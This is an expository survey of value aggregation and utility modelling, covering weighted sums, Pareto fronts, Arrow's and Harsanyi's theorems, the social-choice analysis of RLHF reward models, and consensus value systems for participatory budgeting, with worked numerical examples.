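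Using a weighted sum requires a stricter condition when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a commuter might choose between two gambles, each decided by a coin toss. One gives either a safe, cheap journey or a dangerous, expensive one. The other gives either a safe, expensive journey or a dangerous, cheap one. The chances of a safe journey and of a cheap one are the same in both gambles, so a weighted sum gives them the same expected utility. But a commuter who dreads a journey that is both dangerous and expensive would prefer the second.

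### Compromises that no weights select

The shared car is efficient because each alternative is worse on at least one value. The bus is less safe, and her own car costs more. But no weights give the shared car the highest weighted sum. The bus still scores highest when the safety weight is below 0.75, and her own car does when it is above 0.75. At exactly 0.75, those two tie at 0.675 and the shared car scores 0.65.

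On a graph with safety on one axis and low cost on the other, the efficient options form the Pareto front. Maximizing a weighted sum is equivalent to sliding a straight line in from the best corner until it touches an option, with the weights setting the line's slope. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses this picture to explain why no choice of weights selects an option where the front curves inwards. The shared car is such an option, because it lies just inside the line between the bus and her own car.

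*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports the same problem in reinforcement learning experiments. A program that used weighted sums, with eleven different sets of weights, missed efficient solutions where the front curved inwards, while a program that tracked the whole front found most of them. The shape of the front may not explain the entire gap, because the weighted-sum program also lost some solutions it had found earlier in training.

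The limitation disappears if the agent can mix its options. If the commuter alternates between the bus and her own car, her average scores are 0.7 for safety and 0.6 for low cost, which is as safe as the shared car and cheaper. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) cites a proof that weighted sums can recover every efficient solution if the agent may randomise freely, but notes that this assumption may be too strong in practice. According to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the front has no inward curves in a standard class of problems where later rewards count for less and the agent's decision rule stays fixed.

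Mixing helps little with a decision that people make only once. A municipality that tosses a coin between a large wind farm and an untouched landscape gets one or the other, not a compromise. The weights don't determine the mix either, because at a safety weight of 0.75, the bus, her own car and every way of alternating between them have the same utility.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method for learning a society's value systems only on simulated people whose behaviour came from the parts of the front that weighted sums can reach. The tests therefore don't show how the method would treat someone who prefers a compromise like the shared car.

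Formulas that add less utility for each further gain on a value can select such compromises. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as a natural way to represent fairness or caution about risk. These formulas make learning harder because an agent can no longer calculate its total utility by adding up the utility of each step. For example, the value of a safe journey on Friday depends on how safe the rest of the week was.

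Earlier methods for such formulas needed far more data than ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper proves that a new method needs about as much data as the best ordinary methods, which need roughly four times as many samples to halve the error. A modeller now has less reason to choose a weighted sum just because it is easier to compute.

### Values without an exchange rate

Philosophers call values incommensurable when they have no rate of exchange, and some values may be like this. Suppose a woman cannot choose between a job near her ageing parents and a job she would love in another city. The second employer then offers another €100 a year. If the jobs had been exactly equal, the raise would make the second job better, but she is still torn. On this argument, neither job was better and they were not equal either. A utility function can't represent that, because it assigns each job a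 number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Treating some values as tradeable for money also seems to misunderstand them. Someone who would betray a friend for a large enough sum is not very loyal. An agent with weights on both loyalty and money will betray a friend for some sum, unless the modeller caps the scores or forbids the betrayal.

Perhaps the woman is just unsure which job is better. She doesn't know how either would turn out, and €100 is small compared with that uncertainty. A random utility model would then describe her well enough by giving her a probability of about one half of choosing each job. Uncertainty probably explains many hard choices, but it doesn't explain a choice where she would still be torn if she knew exactly how both jobs would go.

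A modeller can leave some options unranked, producing what mathematicians call a partial order. *Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty* (López-García, Criado and Such, 2026) replaces fixed weights with a range of permitted weights, so each action gets a range of scores. The paper mainly addresses the bias that arbitrary weights introduce, but the idea also suits people who have no exact rate of exchange between their values.

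Suppose the commuter's weight on safety could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. The bus then scores between 0.69 and 0.78, her own car between 0.50 and 0.65, and the shared car between 0.58 and 0.64, so the bus scores highest at every weight in that range. If the weight could be as high as 0.9, the score ranges for the bus and her own car would overlap, and neither would score highest at every weight.

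Two options can have overlapping ranges even when one is better at every permitted set of weights. For example, a second bus that was slightly worse than the first on both values would have an overlapping range, but no weights would favour it. It is safer to compare the options at each permitted set of weights than to compare their ranges.

An assistant can hand unranked options back to the person, but a simulated commuter has to choose one. Partial orders can also leave an agent worse off after several choices. Suppose the woman's agent holds the offer in the other city with the extra €100 and treats it as unranked against the job near her parents. It may swap the offer for the job near her parents. If it later swaps that job for the one in the other city without the €100, it ends up with something worse than it had at the start. To prevent this, the agent has to remember what it has given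 up and refuse anything worse than that.

Satisficing, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, avoids exchange rates by looking for a good enough option instead of the best one. Perello-Moragues and Noriega regard values as incommensurable and draw on this idea in *Using Agent-Based Simulation to understand the role of values in policy-making*. They simulate farmers who share a river and are either happy or unhappy. Some farmers care about money and having enough water for their crops, while others care less about money and more about the river.

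Perello-Moragues and Noriega compare a policy that lets farms expand with one that forbids expansion and limits water use. The first raises farmers' average money faster, but the river repeatedly falls below the recommended level. They report money and river flow separately, so the policy-makers have to negotiate over the two.

Satisficing works well as long as some option meets every target. In a drought, there may be no policy that keeps both the farms and the river above their minimums. Policy-makers then have to lower at least one target and face the trade-off that the targets had let them avoid.

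Some defenders of utility functions reply that choices reveal how much of one value is traded for another anyway. If the commuter takes the bus rather than her car, she acts as if her weight on safety were at most 0.75. A government that refuses to spend €50 million on a safer junction has implicitly limited what it will pay to prevent the expected deaths.

However, researchers can infer only a limit on the rate from a single choice, and they need many reasonably consistent choices to infer the rate itself. If someone puts safety strictly first, no number of choices will give them a finite rate. If the woman picks a job by tossing a coin, they can't tell from the result how she values her parents against her work.

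The reply is good enough for a simulation, which only has to reproduce what people do. It is weaker for an assistant that advises the woman, because a rate inferred from a choice she made while torn is a poor basis for making her next choice for her.

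## Comparing and adding utilities across people

The commuter and her neighbour, who gives safety a weight of 0.9, decide to travel to work together. The commuter's utilities are 0.60 for the car and 0.72 for the bus, and the neighbour's are 0.75 and 0.63. Their utilities add up to exactly 1.35 for each vehicle.

The tie depends on the rule that each person's weights add up to 1. If the neighbour cares twice as much as the commuter about how they travel, the neighbour's weights should be 1.8 and 0.2, and the car should win by 2.10 to 1.98. An agent that acts only for the neighbour can ignore the difference, but one that acts for both people needs an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains or loses more utility than another.

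### What each scale assumes

Suppose three people rate two options from 0 to 10. A gives X 10 and Y 1, while B and C each give X 5 and Y 7. The winner depends on the scale:

| Scale | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings as given | 20 | 15 |
| Each person's ratings stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Each person's ratings divided by their sum | 1.74 | 1.26 |

Adding the ratings as given assumes that a point means the same for everyone. That may be reasonable if A would lose her home under Y and X would slightly spoil the view for B and C, but it is a mistake if A just tends to use the ends of the scale.

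Stretching the scales assumes that the gap between the best and worst options on the list matters equally to everyone. With only two options, this amounts to a majority vote, so B's two-point preference counts as much as A's nine-point one. Dividing by the sum assumes that everyone has the same amount of utility to distribute. The energy survey in Súdwest-Fryslân built in this assumption by giving each resident 100 points.

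Adding an option can also reverse the result on stretched scales, as the bicycle did for the commuter. If A rates a third option, Z, at 5, and B and C rate it at 0, then X rises from 0 to 0.71 on B's and C's stretched scales. X now beats Y by 2.43 to 2, although Z is nobody's favourite and nobody has changed their mind about X or Y.

Asking people what they would pay for their favourite option doesn't make their utilities comparable, because €100 usually means less to a rich person than to a poor one.

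### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow tried to do without such comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes his view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". He asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
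- The group ranking is consistent, so if P is above Q and Q is above R, P is above R.
- If everyone prefers P to Q, the group ranking puts P above Q.
- The group ranking of P and Q depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No one person's preferences always determine the group ranking.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five. The difficulty already appears when three colleagues have to decide how their office should spend its travel budget:

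| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Parking | Bus passes | Bicycle shed |
| Emil | Bus passes | Bicycle shed | Parking |
| Farid | Bicycle shed | Parking | Bus passes |

Parking beats bus passes by two votes to one, bus passes beat the shed by two to one, and the shed beats parking by two to one. Any consistent ranking has to overrule one of these majorities. The votes give no reason to overrule one rather than another, and the fourth condition doesn't allow the rule to use information from outside a pair to rank that pair.

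Adding people's ratings can produce a group ranking. Suppose Dora gives parking 10, bus passes 9 and the shed 0. Emil gives bus passes 10, the shed 1 and parking 0, and Farid gives the shed 10, parking 3 and bus passes 0. Bus passes win with 19 points, against 13 for parking and 11 for the shed. They beat parking even though Dora and Farid both prefer parking, because Dora and Farid prefer it by only 1 and 3 points, while Emil prefers bus passes by 10.

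The economist Amartya Sen argued that a planner who ranks options by how well off people would be may use comparable measurements of welfare as well as preferences. Using these measurements relaxes the fourth condition. The group ranking of two options still depends only on what people think of those two, but it can now reflect how strongly they feel. A sum of comparable utilities meets the other four conditions in their original form.

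Cardinal utilities alone are not enough to compare or add utilities across people. If each person's scale can be stretched separately, Emil's 10-point gap between the options could just as well be 1 point or 1,000, so we can't compare it with Dora's 1-point gap. Rescaling each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1 fixes the scales, but the group's ranking of two options can then depend on a third, as it did with Z.

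Adding utilities across people requires that differences in utility be comparable between people, but not levels. Adding 100 to all of Emil's ratings would not change which option has the highest total. A rule that favours whoever is worst off requires comparable levels instead, because we have to know who that person is.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Comparable utilities allow a modeller to add, but they allow other rules too. The economist John Harsanyi tried to show that adding is the only acceptable rule. The philosopher Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out his aggregation theorem for a fixed population and a set of lotteries, which give each outcome a probability. It has three conditions:

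- Each person's ranking of the lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking of the lotteries obeys them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The overall ranking must then follow the expected sum of individual utilities, each suitably scaled. These are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which come from choices between gambles. Suppose a person's best outcome has a utility of 1 and her worst has a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 0.7.

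A case with two people shows why the conditions lead to a sum. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether Dora gets a utility of 1 and Emil 0, or the reverse. In another, it decides whether both get 1 or both get 0. Each of them has a 50% chance of 1 in either gamble, so the two gambles are equally good for both and must be equally good overall. If W is the overall value of an outcome, then:

W(1, 0) + W(0, 1) = W(1, 1) + W(0, 0)

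With W(0, 0) set at 0, the value of benefiting both people is the value of benefiting Dora plus the value of benefiting Emil.

Someone who cares about equality can reject the claim that the gambles are equally good, because the second always leaves Dora and Emil equal and the first never does. Greaves notes that believing equality is intrinsically valuable is a principled reason to reject the theorem's third condition.

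The theorem also doesn't determine how much each person counts, since W(1, 0) could be five times W(0, 1). Greaves accepts this and concludes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum. The theorem therefore leaves open the choice of scale that decided between X and Y.

Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that utilities derived from gambles may not measure welfare. Suppose Dora and Emil are each indifferent between a welfare level of 4 and a coin toss between 1 and 9. Their utilities for welfare levels of 1, 4 and 9 can then be the square roots, 1, 2 and 3. Giving Dora 9 and Emil 1 produces a total utility of 4, and so does giving each of them 4. The two outcomes are therefore equally good by Harsanyi's sum, although total welfare is 10 in the first and 8 in the second. On this reading, the theorem supports giving extra weight to people who are worse off rather than maximising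 total welfare.

Harsanyi saw no point in using one number for a person's welfare and another for her interests when comparing policies, and called the practice a "cumbersome camouflage operation". In an imagined dialogue, Sen said his welfare numbers came from introspection.

Greaves sides with Harsanyi. She argues that before decision theory, "well-being" had no meaning precise enough to settle whether one gain was twice as large as another. On her view, Harsanyi gave a vague term an exact meaning rather than confusing two quantities. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considers other attempts to rescue Harsanyi's interpretation. He finds one of them, by the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse, inadequate, though he concedes that it identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked.

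Even if Greaves is right about the word, a modeller still has to choose which numbers to add. Researchers derive most survey-based value weights from ratings or from choices without stated risks, so these weights are not von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, and Harsanyi's theorem gives no direct reason to add them.

### Utility curves over life satisfaction

For life satisfaction, researchers have collected both ratings and choices between gambles. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 people in the UK. Participants read about five people, ranging from one who loves their job, family and daily sport to one who is too ill to work and always lonely. They rated how satisfied each person would be, and the median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

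In the personal gambles, participants chose between one of these lives for certain and a medical decision that could lead to a better or a worse one. In the societal gambles, they acted as policy-makers, choosing between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that made some people better off and others worse off. The policy would affect the participants too, but they did not know whether they would gain or lose.

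The researchers started with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse outcome and lowered it, if necessary to one in a million, until the participant accepted. If p is the chance at which she is indifferent:

utility of the certain life = p × utility of the worse life + (1 − p) × utility of the better life

The loss therefore counts (1 − p) / p times as much as the gain. In each gamble that did not involve death, the median ratio was 2.2 for personal risk and 6.1 for society. A ratio of 2.2 corresponds to someone who refuses a 1 in 2 chance of the worse life but accepts a 1 in 5 chance. A ratio of 6.1 corresponds to someone who refuses a 1 in 5 chance but accepts a 1 in 10 chance.

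79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality in society. Inequality aversion had no significant correlation with political views (−0.05). If ratings measure welfare, most participants' utilities are curved functions of welfare, as in the square-root example. Cooper and colleagues argue that the steps on a rating scale can feel equal without adding equal utility.

Harsanyi's second argument for summing utilities rests on what a person would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. It implies that participants should be as averse to inequality as they are to personal risk, but 73% were more averse to inequality. The comparison is confounded because the personal gambles came first and had a medical setting.

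Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45. Cooper and colleagues calculated what level, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution:

| Gambles used | Mean of the utility curves | Median of the utility curves |
|---|---|---|
| Personal risk | 6.99 | 6.80 |
| Societal inequality | 6.53 | 5.69 |

Before taking the mean, they divided each person's curve by its standard deviation across the UK distribution, which they interpret as giving everyone equal "voting" power. This is another way of fixing the scale, and it assumes that the present spread of lives matters equally to everyone. The median doesn't need that assumption but ignores how strongly people feel. For the societal gambles, using the median instead of the mean changes the answer by 0.84 points.

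The estimates also depend on how much weight people give to small probabilities. When the researchers assumed that participants overweighted them as much as the median person in an earlier experiment, the estimated drop from 7.45 was 0.30 to 0.74 points, rather than 0.46 to 1.76. Most participants clearly disliked inequality, but how much they would give up to avoid it is much less certain.

### Many people in one model

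Developers face the same problem when they train AI systems on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two responses from a language model. Developers pool the choices, fit one Bradley-Terry model that gives each response a score, and train the language model to produce responses with high scores. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes these scores as the utility function of a "mythical" user.

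*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this model ranks responses by their Borda count. In the traditional form of this voting rule, a voter who ranks three options gives them 2, 1 and 0 points. A response's count is equivalent to its average win rate against the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

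The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every response. The best-fitting scores then make each response's predicted average win rate equal to its observed one. Since the predicted rate rises with the score, a response that wins more often gets a higher score.

Win rates measure how many people prefer a response, but not directly how much they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poorer families. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly helps most users but greatly harms poorer students.

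The Borda count also breaks Arrow's fourth condition. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one, so the short answer ranks first. Developers then add a paraphrase of the long answer that everyone likes slightly less than the original. The long answer wins 40% of comparisons with the short one and 100% with the paraphrase, for an average of 70%. The short answer wins 60% of comparisons with each of the other two, so the long answer now ranks first. As Halpern and colleagues point out, language models produce many near-duplicates, and their number can reflect how developers sampled the responses more than what people want.

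Users can also exploit the rule. A student who wants more information about grants could claim to dislike every competing answer to lower those answers' win rates. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that such incentives to misreport preferences make the training vulnerable.

A single score per response also can't reproduce a cycle like the one over the travel budget. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general preferences, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of people comparing responses grows. Cycles should be much rarer on questions where most people agree.

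Scores that are weighted sums of features, like the utility functions built from value surveys, can contradict a preference that a majority, or even everyone, holds. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines such cases. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, so the best overall fit may misrank a pair on which people agree. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Hollender and Kraiczy found a way to reweight the training objective so that the scores again match unanimous and majority preferences.

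### How much average utility is lost

How consistently people choose gives some information about how strongly they feel. Suppose the ratings that A, B and C gave X and Y, divided by 10, are their true utilities. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies each difference in utility by a number β, and a larger β means more consistent choices. If β is 1, A chooses X 71% of the time, while B and C each choose it 45% of the time. X then wins 54% of all comparisons, in line with its higher average utility. If β is 10, A almost always chooses X, while B and C each choose it 12% of the time, so X wins 41% of all comparisons.

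Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility they could have had. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that β is the same for everyone.

They show that some distortion is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. For example, suppose β is 10 and 32% of users give one response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The remaining 68% give that response 0 and all others 0.1. The enthusiasts almost always choose their favourite, but the rest reject it only 73% of the time because their preference is weak. Every response therefore wins half of its comparisons against every other, so no method can identify the enthusiasts' favourite from the data, although its average utility is 0.32 and that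 of every other response is 0.07.

With the best choice of numbers for such examples, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is:

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Gölz and colleagues also prove that the Borda count's distortion is at most the square of this number. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove that it is at most double. The formulas give these values:

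| β | Chance of choosing an option with utility 1 over one with utility 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Borda limit, Gölz and colleagues | Borda limit, Alipour and Goyal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The newer limit is better only when β is above about 3.8. For large β it is nearly exact, because Gölz and colleagues found cases in which the Borda count's distortion is close to β. The guarantees get worse as people become more consistent, since someone who always picks her favourite doesn't reveal how much she prefers it.

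An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average, rather than giving each response a score, so it can handle cycles. For the travel budget, it would choose each of the three options with equal probability. This is little help with a one-off decision but suits a chatbot that answers many people.

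In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the original one, which can greatly increase the distortion of the usual method. Suppose most comparisons involve a response that the original model almost never gives. The scores of the other responses then depend mainly on how often they beat that one, and training can favor the wrong response among those the model does give. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can grow exponentially with β here, while the guarantee for Nash learning still holds.

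These are worst cases, and losses on real preferences may be much smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. It measured distortion separately in six overlapping groups, including some based on age and coffee expertise. In the group that fared worst, Nash learning for the whole population had an average distortion of 1.28. A new method that lets the choice of coffee depend on a person's groups reduced this to 1.08.

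Serving the coffees at random gave the worst-off group 1.12, more than it got from a single policy learned for everyone. The new method did only slightly better than chance here. Its advantage was larger (1.07 against 1.74) in a second test, which used AI-generated ratings of six answers to a science question, two of them wrong. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups partly by judgement after seeing some of the data, which may have favoured their method.

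All of these results take average utility as the goal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends that goal for AI training by arguing that adding utilities follows from widely accepted axioms. Harsanyi's axioms, however, concern preferences between lotteries, not how consistently people choose. In a Bradley-Terry model, users who choose carelessly appear to have weaker preferences, so they count for less in the total. The coffee study avoids this by using rescaled ratings as utilities, but it has to assume that one rescaled point represents the same amount of utility for every drinker.

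## Computing a shared value system, or several

Researchers can merge people's value systems into one and let a single agent use it to choose, instead of combining everyone's utilities for each option. A municipality could apply a shared value system to next year's proposals, which nobody has rated yet, and publish the value system so that residents can criticise it.

### The value system nearest to everyone

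Lera-Leri and colleagues look for the value system that lies closest to all the individual ones. They do this in two steps, one for the promotion scores and one for the weights or rankings of the values. For a single number, such as the weight on safety, they minimise this distance:

distance = (Σ n(i) × |x − x(i)|^p)^(1/p)

Here x(i) is person i's number, x is the shared number and n(i) is person i's influence. The analyst chooses a value of p from 1 to infinity. A higher p makes one large gap count more compared with several small ones.

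Suppose five colleagues give safety weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9:

| p | Shared weight | What it is | Sum of the gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Median | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.42 | Mean | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| ∞ | 0.55 | Midpoint of the extremes | 1.35 | 0.35 |

With p = 1, raising the shared weight by 0.01 moves it 0.01 closer to everyone above it and 0.01 farther from everyone below it. The sum of distances is therefore smallest at the median, where as many people are above as below. The result would be the same if the colleague at 0.9 had answered 0.5.

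With p = 2, each gap is squared. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ n(i) × (x − x(i)) = 0, so x is the mean, weighted by influence. As p rises further, the largest gap outweighs all the others, and at infinity only the largest gap counts. It is smallest when x is halfway between 0.2 and 0.9, at 0.55. Neither the three colleagues in the middle nor the influence weights n(i) then affect the result.

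### Are the names right?

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian, following earlier work that linked these distances to the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Rawls. The names would fit if each unit of distance reduced everyone's utility by the same amount. But the distance only measures how far a person's numbers are from the shared ones, and she may lose no utility when it grows.

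If the five colleagues score the car and the bus as the commuter does, each prefers to drive only if their weight on safety is above 0.75. By that threshold, four want the bus and the fifth wants the car. All three shared weights in the table are below 0.75 and so favor the bus. Moving from the "utilitarian" weight of 0.30 to the "egalitarian" 0.55 nearly halves the fifth colleague's distance from the consensus without changing the outcome.

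Rawls was also concerned with the people who are worst off, who may not have the most unusual values. A rich resident with extreme views can determine the midpoint, while a poor resident with ordinary views has no influence on it. People can also shift the midpoint by exaggerating. If the colleague at 0.9 claims a weight of 1.0, the shared weight rises from 0.55 to 0.60, but the median doesn't change. It seems clearer to call the three results a median, a mean and a midpoint.

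### Thirty-four countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on the simplified value systems they had built for 34 European countries, in which the weight on religiosity is the share of people who call religion important. They ran it once with equal influence for every country and once with influence in proportion to population. The last column shows what their population-based numbers give in a weighted sum:

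| p | Weight on religiosity, countries equal | Weight on religiosity, by population | Total for parenthood by homosexual couples, by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | −0.07 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 | −0.12 |

Weighting countries by population lowers the consensus weight on religiosity at low values of p, because large countries such as Germany, France and Britain lean towards permissiveness. Population makes no difference at p = ∞, where the consensus is 0.58, the midpoint between the lowest national weight (0.22, the Czech Republic) and the highest (0.94, Georgia). It would still be 0.58 if the share of Germans who call religion important doubled from 36% to 72%.

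When influence depends on population, permissiveness ranks above religiosity at p = 2 and below it at p = 3. Lera-Leri and colleagues highlight this swap, but it does not change the sign of either total in the weighted sum. The total for divorce is positive throughout. The total for parenthood by homosexual couples turns negative earlier, between p = 1 and p = 2, while permissiveness still ranks first. It turns negative because the shared promotion scores change as well as the weights. This sign change affects a decision, and an analyst who checked only the order of the values would miss it.

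### A table of zeros and a table of halves

The second test used the value systems of 795 participants in the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, all with equal influence. Each participant had a ranking of five values and a table of ones and zeros showing which values mattered to them for which policy. The shared ranking gives each value an average position, where 1 is the most important:

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
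|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At p = ∞, all five values tie at 3, because each value has at least one participant who ranks it first and another who ranks it last. Those two rankings are enough to put the value at 3, however the other 793 participants rank it.

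The shared table of values and policies is uninformative at both ends of the scale, because all its cells are equal at each end. At p = 1, each cell is the median of the participants' ones and zeros. No cell has a 1 for more than half of the participants, so every cell is 0. The highest share of ones is 45.2%, for leadership as a reason for letting the municipality take charge, followed by self-determination as a reason for residents to generate their own energy (39.6%) and nature as a reason for having a few large sites (34.9%). At p = ∞, every cell is 0.5, because at least one participant has a 1 there and at least one has a 0.

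Neither table can guide a decision, because all six policies get the same total whatever the weights are. Using the mean instead distinguishes the policies, because each cell then shows the share of participants with a 1. With equal weights, the policy led by the municipality gets 0.79, the one led by residents 0.78 and the one with a few large sites 0.52, while the other three get between 0.20 and 0.26. This ranking is almost the same as the one based on the points that residents gave the policies directly.

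The zeros come partly from the method used to estimate the individual tables, which often removed values that a participant had not mentioned. Most participants therefore had few ones, so a majority was unlikely to have a one in any given cell.

### Choosing p

For participatory budgets, Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = 1 when turnout is high and voters resemble the population, and p = ∞ when a minority needs special care, for example when a city decides whether to replace stairs with ramps. When richer residents vote more often, they suggest an intermediate p to give more weight to the values of poorer residents.

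The first recommendation is sensible, but the other two favor people whose values are far from the majority's, who are not necessarily disadvantaged. Suppose most residents give accessibility a weight of 0.1, wheelchair users give it 0.5 and one resident gives it 0. The midpoint between the lowest and highest weights is 0.25, which helps the wheelchair users. If a single enthusiast then gives it 0.9, the midpoint rises to 0.45 and the wheelchair users no longer affect it. An intermediate p also gives more influence to people with unusual values, whether they are rich or poor. To correct for turnout, the analyst can change n(i) instead. If poorer residents vote half as often as richer ones, each of their value systems can count twice.

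The same p can also have different effects on different datasets. Lera-Leri and colleagues calculated the p at which the consensus becomes practically the same as at p = ∞. For the European countries, it was 6 for the weights and 7 for the promotion scores. For the Dutch participants, it was 13 for the rankings and 15 for the tables. A p of 8 therefore gives practically the midpoint for the European countries, but not for the Dutch participants in Súdwest-Fryslân. They advise decision-makers to plot the consensus for a range of p and look at how the gaps change before choosing one. In the Dutch rankings, going from p = 1 to p = ∞ cut the largest gap from 3 positions to 2 but raised the average gap by up to 8%.

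### One word, two meanings

People who use the same word for a value may score actions on it in opposite ways. If gun ownership scores 1 on security for a gun owner and −1 for a supporter of gun control, the mean is 0, which would imply that guns have nothing to do with security, a view neither of them holds.

Abia Alonso and colleagues distinguish personal judgements, where each person has their own promotion scores, from universal ones, where everyone shares the same scores. They recommend merging personal judgements only when the differences are small. Universal judgements suit subjects that leave little room for interpretation, such as traffic, where security nearly always means a low chance of an accident. They suit subjects like guns only after people have agreed on a definition of security, because otherwise the analyst's definition determines the result.

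Another solution is to split the value. If the list contains "personal security" and "public security", the gun owner and the supporter of gun control can agree on how gun ownership scores on each and differ only in their weights. Averaging their weights produces a compromise, while averaging two opposite meanings does not. As with the branches of a value tree, the modeller has to divide the original weight between the two new values.

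Splitting values into finer ones works less well when people disagree about facts. Two people may both care about their families' safety but disagree about whether a gun in the house increases it, a question that evidence could settle but a finer list of values could not.

A city can also let people discuss their values before it merges their value systems, or instead of merging them. Abia Alonso and colleagues point out that a municipality that can't afford surveys could ask a panel of citizens to draft a shared value system. Discussion can reveal that people mean different things by the same word, but it can also push a group towards conformity or extremes. In the Delphi method, experts answer questionnaires anonymously over several rounds, which reduces social pressure.

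### Judging a consensus by its decisions

A shared value system can be close to each person's own and still lead to decisions that most of the group reject. For example, five commuters might give safety weights of 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, with the three at 0.8 preferring the car. The mean weight is 0.72, which selects the bus.

The problem gets worse when people's promotion scores differ too. Greta and Hugo both score the car at 0.3 on low cost and the bus at 0.9:

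| | Weight on safety | Safety of the car | Safety of the bus | Utility of the car | Utility of the bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Hugo | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Mean value system | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Greta and Hugo both prefer the bus, but an agent with the mean of their value systems drives, because the mean combines Greta's concern for safety with part of Hugo's fear of buses. Neither of them has both. Any p above 1 gives the same result here, because with two people each shared number is halfway between their individual numbers. An agent that maximized the sum of their utilities would take the bus.

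Abia Alonso and colleagues propose a principle that would prevent this, called minimal decision divergence. It measures the distance between two value systems by how much the resulting decisions differ. In a participatory budget, each resident's value system would lead to a set of funded proposals. The program would look for a shared value system whose set is as similar as possible to the residents' sets. For Greta and Hugo, it would have to choose one that leads to funding the bus.

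They have not yet built such a method, and they warn that it may need too much computation. The result would also depend on the list of proposals, so a value system that suits this year's list might do badly on next year's. And if the program already has data on what each resident would fund, it could count those choices as votes. A shared value system is worth the extra work only if it also guides later decisions or gives reasons that residents recognise. The obvious test is to compare its choices with residents' choices on proposals not used to calculate it.

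### Several agreements instead of one

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, let people form groups, each with its own shared value system. Each participant's agent starts with that person's value system and two tolerances, one for promotion scores and one for weights. Two agents form a link if their differences are within both agents' tolerances. In each round, an agent moves towards the agents it is linked to and is also pulled back towards its starting point. The program then rechecks the differences, cuts links that no longer meet the tolerances and adds new ones that do. The pull towards the starting point weakens over time, so the agents in each connected group end up with the same value system.

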